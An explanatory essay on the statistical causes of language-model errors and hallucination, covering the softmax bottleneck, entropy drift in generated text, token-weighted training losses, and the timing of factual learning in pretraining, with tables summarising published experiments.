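*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and D = 1, so the hidden vector is a single number h. For example, the tokens could be "hot", "warm" and "cold", with stored numbers of 0.71, 0.55 and 0.29. Each token's score is its stored number multiplied by h. If h is positive, "hot" has the highest score and "cold" the lowest. If h is negative, the order reverses. "Warm" is in the middle either way, so this model can never make it the most likely token.

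Now suppose that the label on a tap reads "hot" in 70% of texts and "cold" in the other 30%, and never "warm". The model can't reproduce this. The loss is lowest at h ≈ 2.5:

| Token | Share of texts | Model with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 70% | 50% |
| warm | 0% | 33% |
| cold | 30% | 17% |

The model gives a third of its probability to "warm", a word that no writer used. Raising h could cut "warm" to 1%, but "cold" would then fall to about six in a million, and the loss would rise from 1.02 to 3.6 nats. Log loss is mass-covering, so it penalizes losing the true "cold" more than keeping the false "warm".

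The same limit applies to larger models. A model's log-probabilities form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The output layer builds every row by combining the same D fixed rows, and the softmax then subtracts a constant from each row, which brings in one more fixed row, a row of ones. Every row is therefore a combination of D + 1 fixed rows, so the table's *rank* is at most D + 1. If the true table has a higher rank, no setting of the parameters can match it. Zhilin Yang and colleagues described this limit, called the *softmax bottleneck*, in 2018.

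### Errors in GPT-2

Finlayson and colleagues looked for the bottleneck's effects in GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. Their method relies on the fact that, at the loss minimum, the average of the stored numbers is the same whether we weight them by the true probabilities or by the model's. In the tap example, both averages are 0.584. They agree because the gradient on h is the difference between them, and the gradient is zero at the minimum.

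We can therefore test a suspicious token by checking whether some distribution without it has the same average. Without "warm", 70% "hot" and 30% "cold" gives the same average of 0.584, so the model's probability for "warm" may come entirely from the bottleneck. Without "cold", "warm" would need a probability of 79%, more than twice what the model gives it. Finlayson and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no token's true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's, so they discard "warm", the second most probable token, and keep "cold", the least probable. The usual remedy, cutting off every token below some probability, would discard "cold" first.

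They tested this on four sizes of GPT-2 against an ordinary cut-off that rejected the same proportion of human text. With strict cut-offs, the new method's text was more similar to human writing at every size. For the largest model, the Mauve score rose from 0.87 to 0.90. Using more of the output layer's constraints improved the score further, which suggests that the bottleneck was causing some of the errors. At looser settings neither method was consistently better, and human raters, who did not check facts, only narrowly preferred the new one, by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another.

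### Finding the most likely token

The rank limit is weaker than it looks in the tap example. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that with D = 2 a model can give the most likely token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. They place the tokens at different points on a circle and point the hidden vector at the right one. When the vector's length is zero, all tokens are equally likely, and as the vector grows, the chosen token's probability approaches 1, so each probability in between is reached at some length. A model could therefore make "warm" the most likely token whenever it should be. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend the result from the top token to a fairly large number of the most likely ones, and show that even a random output layer can achieve it.

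In principle, the bottleneck therefore doesn't affect greedy decoding. But the proof for D = 2 doesn't cover the remaining probability, which goes to the right token's neighbours on the circle, or show that training could find such a solution. With 50,000 tokens evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours point in almost the same direction, and giving one token 90% of the probability takes a hidden vector about 370 million times as long as that token's vector.

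Godey and Artzi think the more serious problem is in training. The gradient on the scores has one number per token, but the output layer reduces it to D numbers before it reaches the rest of the network. They measured the loss in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models and report that 95–99% of the gradient's norm, or length, disappears. The surviving part is still 14–31% as long as the original, not 1–5%, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, the signal for the token that occurred kept its sign, while the signal for unlikely tokens became noisier. The earlier layers therefore get their worst feedback about the tokens that probability leaks onto.

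To separate this effect from the rank limit, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text is one symbol repeated. They trained networks with D = 576 on 41 million tokens, although a model with D = 2 could represent the language almost perfectly. With a vocabulary of 16,384, a sample from the trained model repeated its symbol correctly. With a vocabulary of 131,072, the model failed to learn the pattern at any learning rate they tried, and its sample was mostly wrong symbols, even though each symbol had appeared about 300 times in training.

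They also trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on ordinary web text, changing only the width of the output layer. The widest, with D = 4,096, needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest, with D = 32, reached after 11 billion. This comparison is less clean than the one using the invented language, since narrowing the output layer also tightens the rank limit. The simple fixes they tried, such as an extra penalty during training, all slowed learning. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), a more recent paper on the output layer, describes the bottleneck as a limit on both what a model can express and how it learns.

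### How much probability real models misplace

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured how far the Pythia models' predictions are from their training text. He took about 84,000 strings from the training corpus, counted which tokens followed each one, and calculated how much of each model's probability would have to move to match those counts. For a fifth of the strings, at most 0.6% would have to move. These strings were mostly boilerplate, such as fragments of code that always continue the same way.

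The worst mismatches between model and corpus fell into two groups. Most were strings that occur only once or twice, where the model spread its probability over many continuations and the corpus contained just one. That is usually sensible, because a phrase like "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" could continue in many ways. The second, surprising group consisted of strings that occur at least 10,000 times and have many real continuations. One is a fragment of Java code that ends just before the name of a variable. It occurs 14,151 times, and its continuations are about as unpredictable as an even choice among 310 tokens. The 12-billion-parameter model's prediction was as uncertain as an even choice among 1,000 tokens, and 79% of its probability would have had to move to match the corpus. Among these frequent strings, the mismatch was larger when the true continuation was less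 predictable and smaller when the string was longer. Where models didn't match the corpus, they tended to be too uncertain rather than confident in a wrong token.

Izzo also tested whether the rank limit could be responsible. He built a table of scores with the same limit as the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which has a hidden vector of 2,560 numbers, and fitted it directly to the corpus counts, without a network. The table came far closer to the counts than any of the trained models did. The rank limit therefore allows a close fit to the real distributions, at least for these strings, and most of the excess spread must come from somewhere else, such as the rest of the network or the training. However, the table only had to fit 84,000 contexts, while the models made about 300 billion predictions in training, and it might fit less well with more contexts.

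### How small leaks add up

The leak at one token matters more in a long text. As an illustration, suppose that a model puts the same share of its probability on implausible tokens at every step, and that a program draws 500 tokens:

| Probability on bad tokens at each step | Chance of at least one bad token in 500 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 39% |
| 1% | 99.3% |
| 3% | over 99.9999% |

If the model puts 3% of its probability on bad tokens at each step, the chance of getting through all 500 tokens without one is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million. To keep the chance of any bad token below 1%, the model would have to put less than 0.002% on bad tokens at each step. Real leaks vary a lot between positions, so the table shows only how quickly they accumulate.

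A bad token also affects what comes after it. In training, the model always continues text that people wrote. When it generates, it continues its own output, so one strange word puts it in a context unlike anything in the corpus, and its next prediction is likely to be worse.

### Excess entropy

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this build-up by comparing the average per-token entropy of a model's predictions as it generates text with its average per-token log loss on human text. The entropy measures how uncertain the model is while continuing its own output. For a perfect predictor the two averages are equal, because its text has the same distribution as human text. If the entropy is higher, the model has drifted into contexts where it is more uncertain than it would be on human text.

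Their explanation starts from a simple model that has counted the tokens in its training text. The model generates normally until it produces a token that appeared only once in training. It is then *derailed*, and the entropy of every later prediction is higher by a fixed amount C. If the chance of producing such a token is q per step, the expected entropy after t steps is about q × t × C above normal. With q at 0.01% and C at 3 nats, the excess after 1,000 tokens is about 0.3 nats.

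More training data reduces q, at a rate that depends on how many rare tokens the text contains. In many texts, the frequency of the i-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. A smaller α means more rare tokens. Cao and colleagues show that q then shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). They measured α at 1.5 for code, which gives an exponent of −0.33. In prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, so q barely falls, because a larger corpus adds new rare words almost as fast as it makes the old ones familiar. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues uses the same count of things seen once to set the error rate for birthdays, but here the count predicts strange text rather than false dates.

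They then tested 19 base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 programming solutions, starting from 128 tokens of human text and writing up to 1,024 more. Log loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the generated continuations kept rising. On prose, entropy rose about as fast for large models as for small ones.

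The gap between entropy and log loss followed a power law in model size fairly closely. With an exponent of −0.3, doubling the model's size shrinks the gap by about 19%.

| Models | Exponent, prose | Growth in size for a tenfold smaller gap | Exponent, code | Growth in size for a tenfold smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | about 0.0 | no size is enough | −0.2 | 100,000 times |
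| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | −0.13 | 50 million times | −0.35 | 700 times |

Across all four families, the exponent was about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. The simple model had predicted −0.33 for code, −0.10 for stories and +0.09 for Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues point out that at −0.10, cutting the gap to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. The experiments varied only the size of existing models, so that figure assumes data and model size grow together. Three datasets are also few for testing a law about α. The newer families may do better because their developers ended pretraining with smaller amounts of cleaner text, but most developers have not published the details.

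Chatbots nevertheless write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually lowers the entropy, sometimes so much that the largest models are more predictable than human text. Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that makes likely tokens still likelier when a program draws them, does the same. Both raise the log loss on human text, so the model becomes less varied as it becomes more stable. (Llama 3 was an exception to the finding on instruction tuning, perhaps because of a technical fault in how its text was split into tokens.)

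Cao and colleagues prove that adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the model would become after choosing it can close the gap without raising the log loss. The drift is therefore not a necessary consequence of a low log loss. However, the method is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every token at every step.

### Falsehoods made of likely tokens

In the excerpts that Cao and colleagues print, Qwen2.5-14B's high-entropy continuations of Wikipedia are too garbled for anyone to believe. At 5.0 nats per token, a recipe page turns into lines such as "Polymorphous wonders of the Cross Shades Align by universal rights". At 7.6, the text is a jumble of symbols and fragments of code.

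The other excerpts contain the false statements that people might believe. One, at 2.6 nats, is in the range where Cao and colleagues found the best writing. It says a game show debuted on 13 August 2014 and had a showcase "the following evening", on 19 August. Another, at only 0.8 nats, describes a Japanese battleship and dates the outbreak of the Second World War to 1941, two years late. Every token in these sentences is an ordinary continuation of the one before, and lower entropy doesn't make the sentences more accurate.

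Stopping the leak would not make the model reliable on Ines Varga's birthday, because even if it gave probability only to dates, 365 of them would still be equally likely. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues already excludes gibberish, so the errors it predicts would remain in a model that put no probability on implausible tokens.

The two kinds of error can still overlap. "Warm" makes sense on a tap, and it gets its probability because its stored number lies between those for "hot" and "cold". In a large model, tokens with similar uses tend to have similar stored vectors, so some of the leaked probability may land on another city or surname rather than on nonsense. The model would then make a plausible false statement and continue with a fluent paragraph about the wrong city. These experiments did not measure how often that happens.

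## Equal weight for every token

The log loss is an average over tokens, so each token of the date in "Ines Varga's birthday is 14 May" has the same weight as the full stop after it, even though only a wrong date would make the sentence false.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one token in fifty states a fact the model doesn't know, at a loss of 6 nats, which is about the loss on an unknown birthday. The other 49 tokens have an average loss of 2 nats, so the fact accounts for 6 of the 104 nats in total, or about 6%. Reducing the loss on the other 49 tokens by 1% would lower the total by 0.98 nats, about a sixth of the reduction from learning the fact perfectly.

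The example understates the incentive to learn facts in one respect. Much of the 98 nats is entropy that no training can remove, while memorising the date removes nearly all of the 6 nats. A 1% gain elsewhere therefore gets harder to find as training goes on, and networks learn common patterns well before they learn most facts.

Weighting every token equally also gives more weight to facts that appear more often. *PretrainRL* (2026) points out that a common fact may appear hundreds of times as often as a rare one of the same kind, and the loss counts every appearance. A network with limited memory therefore lowers its loss more by storing the common fact.

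### How the loss divides in real text

In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) added up, for each vocabulary entry, the loss of a Pythia model with about 7 billion parameters. About 5% of the entries, mostly very common tokens, accounted for roughly half of the total loss. The model predicts each occurrence of a common token fairly well, but the small losses add up over many occurrences. Because these entries have a lower average loss than rarer tokens, they must also make up more than half of the text.

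Tokens that carry more meaning have a higher average loss. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) examined 600 passages and found that the token people wrote was outside GPT-2's ten most likely guesses 42.4% of the time for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12.0% for function words, such as "the" and "of". Li, Guo and Kumar (2022), in *Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling*, gave models relevant passages to consult and found that the average gain looked small because it was concentrated in a limited set of important tokens.

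*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) measured GPT-J's loss on about 20,000 tokens of text. Names were the hardest kind of word to predict when the model saw only a short stretch of preceding text. With more than about 160 tokens of context, they became easier than ordinary nouns, presumably because a text usually repeats its names and the model can copy them. A method that gives extra weight to every name would therefore put much of that weight on names the model can copy.

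Facts are also hard to count. The corpus behind *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models for studying how knowledge is learned, has labels for about 400 million mentions of people, places and other entities in 3.6 billion tokens, or about one for every nine tokens. But a mention doesn't necessarily state a fact, and some mentions are only implicit. None of these studies separates the loss on unknown facts from the loss on other content words, so they provide no measured figure to compare with the 6% in the invented example.

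The average loss can hide large differences between models. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same amount of computing. One had an ordinary vocabulary, and the other could also use tokens that span several words, like "by the way". The second model had a slightly higher loss, at 0.7482 bits per byte of text against 0.7465. Leaving the tokens "the", "of" and "to" out of the average put the second model ahead by 0.02.

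The model with longer tokens also did better on 25 of 30 tests, and the average score rose from 39.8% to 43.8%. Most of the gain came from multiple-choice questions. On three tests where the model had to produce a fact from memory, its scores changed by +0.7, −0.3 and +1.2 points, so having fewer easy tokens to predict hardly improved its recall.

### Giving informative words more weight

Many researchers have tried replacing the plain average with a weighted one, in which each token's loss is multiplied by a weight w. Ordinary training sets every w to 1. A token with w = 0 still serves as context but contributes nothing to the loss.

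Sadeq, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Improvement of Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, worked with BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They scored each word by its *pointwise mutual information* with its neighbours, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. "Nintendo" scores high because it occurs mostly near a few words, while "the" scores low because it occurs next to almost everything. They turned the scores into weights from 1 to 5, and in some models also hid the informative words more often.

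In the recall test, the models completed sentences that were missing a fact. For each sentence, a model scores 1 divided by the rank it gave the right answer. Its final score is the average, so a model that always ranks the right answer first gets 1.

| Training | Facts from Wikidata (T-REx) | Biographical facts (Google-RE) | Common sense (ConceptNet) | Grammar test (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
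| Equal weights | 0.578 | 0.281 | 0.114 | 31.1 |
| Weights of 1 to 5 | 0.592 | 0.289 | 0.120 | 28.6 |
| Weights, and informative words hidden more often | 0.625 | 0.298 | 0.134 | 28.9 |

The weights alone improved recall by 2–5% on these tests, and the combination improved it by 6–18%. The grammar score fell. Sadeq and colleagues suggest this may be because the loss now gave less weight to function words.

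One example from the paper asks which organisation runs a satellite that measured dust falling on the Amazon. The equally weighted model's top guesses were "unknown", "the" and "unclear". The weighted model's were "nasa", the correct answer, then "brazil" and "amazon". The weighted model had learned more, but it also gave higher probability to specific words, and a specific word is a fabrication when the model hasn't learned the answer. The recall score doesn't distinguish a vague answer from a false one.

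Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, applied a similar idea to next-token models. TF-IDF is a standard score for finding the distinctive words of a document. In their version, a token's weight before rescaling is

(times it occurs in its passage) × (ln((1 + N) / (1 + n)) + 1)

where N is the number of recent passages and n is how many of them contain the token. With N = 128, as in their main experiments, the second factor is 1 for a word that every passage contains and 5.2 for a name that only one contains. The first factor can cancel this advantage. If a passage contains "the" ten times and a person's name once, each "the" gets a weight of 10 and the name gets 5.2. The formula favours words that a passage repeats, and many facts appear only once.

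This method was meant to reduce word-for-word copying of the training text. Across five models, the longest run of tokens copied from a training passage fell by 14% on average, and by 58% in one model whose weights were all trainable. In a printed example, the ordinary model correctly stated that a company of sixty-five soldiers moved to Little Rock in November 1860. The weighted model instead wrote about the arsenal there closing in 1917. This counts as a success for privacy, but the weighted model replaced a true statement with one that nobody checked.

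### Choosing tokens with a second model

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) removed some tokens from the loss altogether. They had tracked the loss on individual tokens while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss stayed low on 51% of the tokens, fell on 26%, rose on 12% and stayed high on 11%, probably because the tokens in this last group were unpredictable.

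The method first trains a *reference model* on a small, carefully chosen dataset. It then computes each token's *excess loss*, the current model's loss minus the reference model's, and trains the current model only on the 60–70% of tokens with the highest excess loss.

Ines Varga's birthday is an example of how such a filter affects facts. A model that has never read the date has a loss of 5.90 nats on it.

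- If the reference model gives the right date a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.11, the excess is 5.79, and the method keeps the token.
- If the text contains a wrong date and the reference model spreads the other 10% evenly over the wrong dates, its loss is 8.20, the excess is −2.30, and the method probably drops the token.
- If neither model knows the date, the excess is zero, and the method ranks the token no higher than one that both models predict perfectly.

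The filter could therefore remove some falsehoods from the training signal, but only those about things the reference model has already learned. It does not prioritize facts that neither model has learned.

On nine tests, mostly of mathematics, the 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% when trained on selected tokens and 21.6% when trained on all tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2% and 55.8%, respectively. On the science part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the smaller model gained only 1.7 points and the larger 2.0. Much of the improvement may come from the data used to train the reference model, which included synthetic mathematics problems. When the reference model was trained on the same web pages as the main model, the best version gained 3.3 points.

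Other researchers have used token selection in fine-tuning, including *ssToken* (2025). *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compares several methods on Llama-3.2-3B, with mathematics as the skill to learn:

| Tokens in the loss | General tests | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.5% | 0.6% | 23.1% |
| All | 40.8% | 16.7% | 28.7% |
| A random selection | 45.3% | 11.3% | 28.3% |
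| Chosen by Rho-1 | 44.9% | 14.7% | 29.8% |
| Chosen by ssToken | 44.8% | 13.9% | 29.4% |

Training on fewer tokens preserved most of the model's general ability, even when the tokens were chosen at random. Choosing them well added about a point to the overall average. The model's score on MMLU, one of the general tests, fell from 56.6% to 51.8% after training on all the tokens and to 55.4% after training on Rho-1's selection, so selection reduced the loss of knowledge but didn't add new knowledge.

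### Weighting by the model's own probabilities

Several recent fine-tuning methods give more weight to tokens that the model already considers likely. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann et al., 2026) lists six weighting rules, five of which use the probability of the token that occurred. The simplest multiplies the loss by that probability. A birthday the model doesn't know then has a weight of 1/365, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The paper also found that the rule reinforces itself, because tokens that start out likely get most of the training and the probabilities of unlikely ones fall towards zero. *PriFT* avoids this by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning.

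Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 10,000 medical questions. Average accuracy on three sets of medical questions rose from 31.4% to 33.4% with equal weights and to 35.8% with weights from the frozen copy. But training on only the less likely half of the tokens did nearly as well, at 35.7%, while training on only the more likely half gave 30.6%. At least in this small experiment, the less likely tokens held more of the medical knowledge. They warn that weighting by probability can hold back learning on subjects unfamiliar to the model.

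Two other methods from 2025 have different goals. *VCORE* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to tokens whose gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient, and reports gains in mathematics and programming. A birthday would probably get little weight, because learning it helps predict hardly any other token. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) bases its weights on how a model's predictions change when it can see much more of the preceding text. The best setting for long documents raised the score on one long-document benchmark from 44.4 to 46.5 but lowered MMLU from 63.4% to 60.2%. A milder setting gave 45.1 and 63.7%.

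Few of these studies bear directly on hallucination, and none counted how often a model makes false statements. Sadeq and colleagues measured recall of facts, and Wang and colleagues measured medical knowledge through multiple-choice questions. The TF-IDF study tested copying, summarising and answering questions about a passage given to the model. The main results for Rho-1 and VCORE are in mathematics and programming.

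Miao and Kearns repeated some examples ten times, which amounts to giving them a weight of ten. Doing this at one stage of training had mixed results, and doing it both early and late did not reduce hallucination in any of the models.

### What equal weights guarantee

The main argument for equal weights is that they make the gradient from each small batch of text unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the gradient of the expected loss over all text. Gong and colleagues note that this makes equal weighting a natural default. Helm and colleagues add that with unlimited data it would be the better choice, because the true distribution would then minimize the loss.

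Unequal weights estimate the gradient of a different loss, which can have a different minimum. If a token v follows some opening with probability P(v) and has weight w(v), the expected loss −Σ P(v) w(v) ln Q(v) is lowest when

Q(v) = w(v) P(v) / Σ w(u) P(u)

For Ines Varga's birthday, suppose that dates have a weight of 5 and "I don't know" has a weight of 1. If writers abstain 2% of the time, the best model abstains 0.4% of the time, and its share of false answers rises from 97.7% to 99.3%. The dates remain equally probable because true and false dates have the same weight. Giving abstentions more weight than dates would make the model abstain more often, but raising abstention to 90% would require 441 times the weight of dates, and the model would then abstain 90% of the time about Einstein too.

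The guarantee still holds if a token's weight depends only on the words before it. Such a weight multiplies the loss of every possible next token by the same amount, so the best probabilities don't change. One of the rules in the *PriFT* list is of this kind, since it uses the model's uncertainty about what comes next. A developer could also give extra weight to whatever follows "birthday is", and the perfect predictor would still be the optimum, provided that no weight is zero.

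The guarantee also has limited value. It concerns how well the model matches the text, which may be false, and a finite network trained on a finite corpus never reaches the minimum. Developers already choose which documents to include, so Helm and colleagues treat token weighting as a finer form of the same choice, in which a weight of zero ignores a token and a higher weight amounts to sampling it more often. I think this answers the objection well in general, but not for hallucination, because extra weight on factual words makes a model abstain less when it should abstain more.

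Equal weighting already favours unknown facts over words the model has mastered, because unknown facts have higher loss, but it hardly favours them over the many other words the model finds difficult. The training push on the correct token's score is one minus the token's probability, so it is 0.10 for an easy token at 0.1 nats, 0.86 for an ordinary uncertain word at 2 nats, and 0.998 for an unknown fact at 6 nats. The fact has three times the loss of the uncertain word but gets only about 15% more push.

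Extra weight could still help a model memorise a birthday from fewer readings, as the gains in recall suggest. If the corpus never gives the birthday, extra weight on dates can't help and makes the model more likely to invent one.

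## Fluency is learned before facts

A network has to read most facts many times before it can state them, but every sentence gives it practice in grammar. Suppose a corpus of 2.5 trillion tokens contains a fact 100 times, spread evenly. After 10 billion tokens, a model has encountered the fact 0.4 times on average and the word "the" hundreds of millions of times. Some well-studied models begin to write well-formed English around this point. A model is therefore fluent for a long stretch of training in which it has learned few facts.

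Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this period in *How do language models learn facts?*, using an experiment small enough that they could control every fact the model read.

### An invented population

The experiment used 64,000 made-up people, each with a unique name and six attributes: a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a current city. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates, which produced sentences like "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". To make a biography, a program picked a person at random, filled in one template per attribute and shuffled the six sentences. A transformer with 44 million parameters then trained on these biographies with the ordinary log loss. With the default settings, it trained on about 32 biographies of each person.

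A model could do well on this text by reciting memorised sentences. To rule that out, Zucchet and colleagues held back five of the 25 templates for testing, a different five for each person, so they tested the model on familiar people in wordings it had never seen applied to them. They measured the loss only on the attribute values. Every template puts the person's name and the type of attribute before the value, so a model that has learned the fact can predict the value with a loss of zero.

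They compared this loss with a *no-knowledge baseline*, the lowest loss a model can reach if it has learned how common each value is but nothing about individuals. There are 500 possible employers, so the baseline for an employer is ln 500, or 6.21 nats. The 5.90 nats for spreading probability evenly over Ines Varga's possible birthdays is a baseline of the same kind. Averaged over the six attributes, the baseline is about 6.8 nats. A model can get below it only by learning something about particular people.

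### Three phases

In a very short first phase, the model learns which values can follow which kind of sentence, for example that a company name follows "works for". This brings its loss down to the baseline.

The loss then stalls there, and the model gets almost no attributes right. The length of the stall is nearly proportional to the number of people, and with twice as many people, each one appears half as often. This suggests that the model needs several biographies of the same person to detect that the attributes belong to that person. Zucchet and colleagues also consider an optimisation explanation, in which the network is stuck at a flat point of the loss, but the proportionality favours the statistical explanation.

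In the third phase the loss drops below the baseline as the model learns who has which attribute. The same pattern appeared with 4,000 to 256,000 people, with networks of up to 400 million parameters, and with a recurrent network in place of attention.

During the stall, the model already writes fluent sentences. It puts a real company where a company belongs, but it is wrong 499 times out of 500. It is also well calibrated, because it gives each company a probability of about 0.2%.

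### Why the loss stalls

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. *Attention layers* move information from one position in the text to another, and *feed-forward layers* process each position separately and work somewhat like a lookup table. According to earlier research on factual recall, an early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token. The feed-forward layers then retrieve what the network has stored about that person, and a late attention layer carries the requested attribute to the position where the model predicts it.

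Zucchet and colleagues argue that the stall is the time the network takes to build this route. Training corrects the network by sending the error in the predicted value back along the same connections. Until the late attention layer links the value to the name, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words, and the feed-forward layers learn little about the person.

To test this, they trained a reference model and saved copies of it along the way. They then restarted training from the same initial parameters but, at every step, replaced the new model's *attention patterns* (how much weight each position gives to each earlier one) with those of a saved copy. When the copy came from after the stall, the new model didn't stall. Among copies saved during the stall, later ones led to faster learning.

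Attention patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because the model then attends to words that indicate the type of value, such as "works for", rather than to the name. Learning what is generally likely therefore seems to temporarily hinder the learning of individual facts. Attention from values to names also started low and rose throughout the stall, but this is only a correlation, so the transplant is better evidence.

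The stall was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, presumably because the model could learn the route from the frequent people and reuse it for the rest. The model then took longer to learn about the rare people. Real text also mentions some people far more often than others, so the stall may be shorter in real pretraining than in the balanced experiment.

### Confident answers about strangers

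Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. The best prediction for an unseen person is the general distribution of values, which gives a loss equal to the baseline. The model's loss on unseen people matched the baseline during the stall but rose above it soon afterwards, as its loss on people in the training data fell. The model had started to give high probabilities to particular wrong values for unseen people while learning the right values for those in the training data.

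Suppose that after the stall the model puts 50% on one employer for a stranger and spreads the rest evenly over the other 499. Its expected loss rises from 6.21 to 6.89 nats. It still names the right company only once in 500 times, as before. But it now gives the same wrong company about half the time, so asking the question several times shows less clearly that it is guessing.

The model was less confident about people it hadn't been trained on than about people it had learned. Its top answer had a lower probability and its predictions were more spread out, so confidence could still help detect fabrications. Zucchet and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the difference would shrink if a network of the same size had to store more people, because similar names would become harder to tell apart.

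Log loss did not correct the overconfidence because unfamiliar people never appear in the training text. The biographies also never leave out a value, so the model has no examples of abstention to learn from. Real corpora keep introducing new people, and log loss penalises overconfident predictions about each one. This may be why Nakkiran and colleagues found that much larger base models were well calibrated on factual questions. New names may not be enough, however, since gradually enlarging the population during training made little difference in the synthetic experiment.

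### Learning new people damages old facts

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. In some runs the loss on the old facts rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, although the model still got some of them right. Mixing old biographies into the new training text reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial drop.

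The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. A toy network with no attention layers, trained on 8,192 arbitrary pairs, showed the same collapse when it had to learn new pairs.

Further training on familiar people did not cause a similar collapse. In one run, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the others. The model learned these 8,000 well but got only about half the attributes of the other 120,000 right. Fine-tuning on the 120,000 raised that share to nearly 70%.

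Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a related pattern in eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which learned to recognise new facts before they could produce them. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then tested it both by asking for the cure and by asking whether a named cure was the right one. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. A model can therefore confirm the right answer when a user suggests it but give a wrong one when asked directly.

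### How facts accumulate in real pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues tested how training on a fact once changes a much larger model. They used OLMo, whose developers publish its training data and its *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. They resumed pretraining from the checkpoints saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the normal training text. In some runs they inserted the passages ten times, 100 training steps apart.

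Each reading raised the probability of the right answer, and the gain then faded until the next one. The share of the gain lost grew with the logarithm of the time elapsed, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Gains from paraphrased passages usually faded more slowly than gains from exact repeats. A model therefore learns a fact when readings come often enough for the gains to build up. Chang and colleagues infer that if the interval between readings exceeds some limit, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They estimated this limit by extending the fading curves and did not observe it directly.

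Reading a text had no more effect on a model after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion, though it had more effect on a model with 7 billion parameters than on one with 1 billion. This fits the account of the stall, since it suggests that the mechanism for storing facts had already formed by 170 billion tokens. Longer training would then teach more facts mainly by repeating them and adding new ones.

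Factual knowledge can also fade when developers continue pretraining on new documents. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that with some training methods, an OLMo model's factual accuracy rose to as much as 49% by the second pass, then fell within a few more passes while perplexity kept improving.

### The order in published checkpoints

Several groups have tested published checkpoints to see when each ability appears. The usual grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

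In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) also used a separate model trained to judge grammar to score text that the checkpoints generated. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) examined word forms, and *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compared grammar with questions about other people's false beliefs. For factual recall, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used 160 well-known facts in *Time Course MechInterp*, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1,197 in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*.

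| Tokens read | Model | What the model could do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 billion | Pythia | Choice of the right word form levels off | *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* |
| 5–13 billion | OLMo 2 | Write well-formed prose | Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier |
| 25 billion | OLMo 2 | Score over 80% on all 67 kinds of BLiMP item | *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* |
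| about 105 billion | OLMo | Recall 80% of the facts about places and similar subjects | Hakimi and colleagues |
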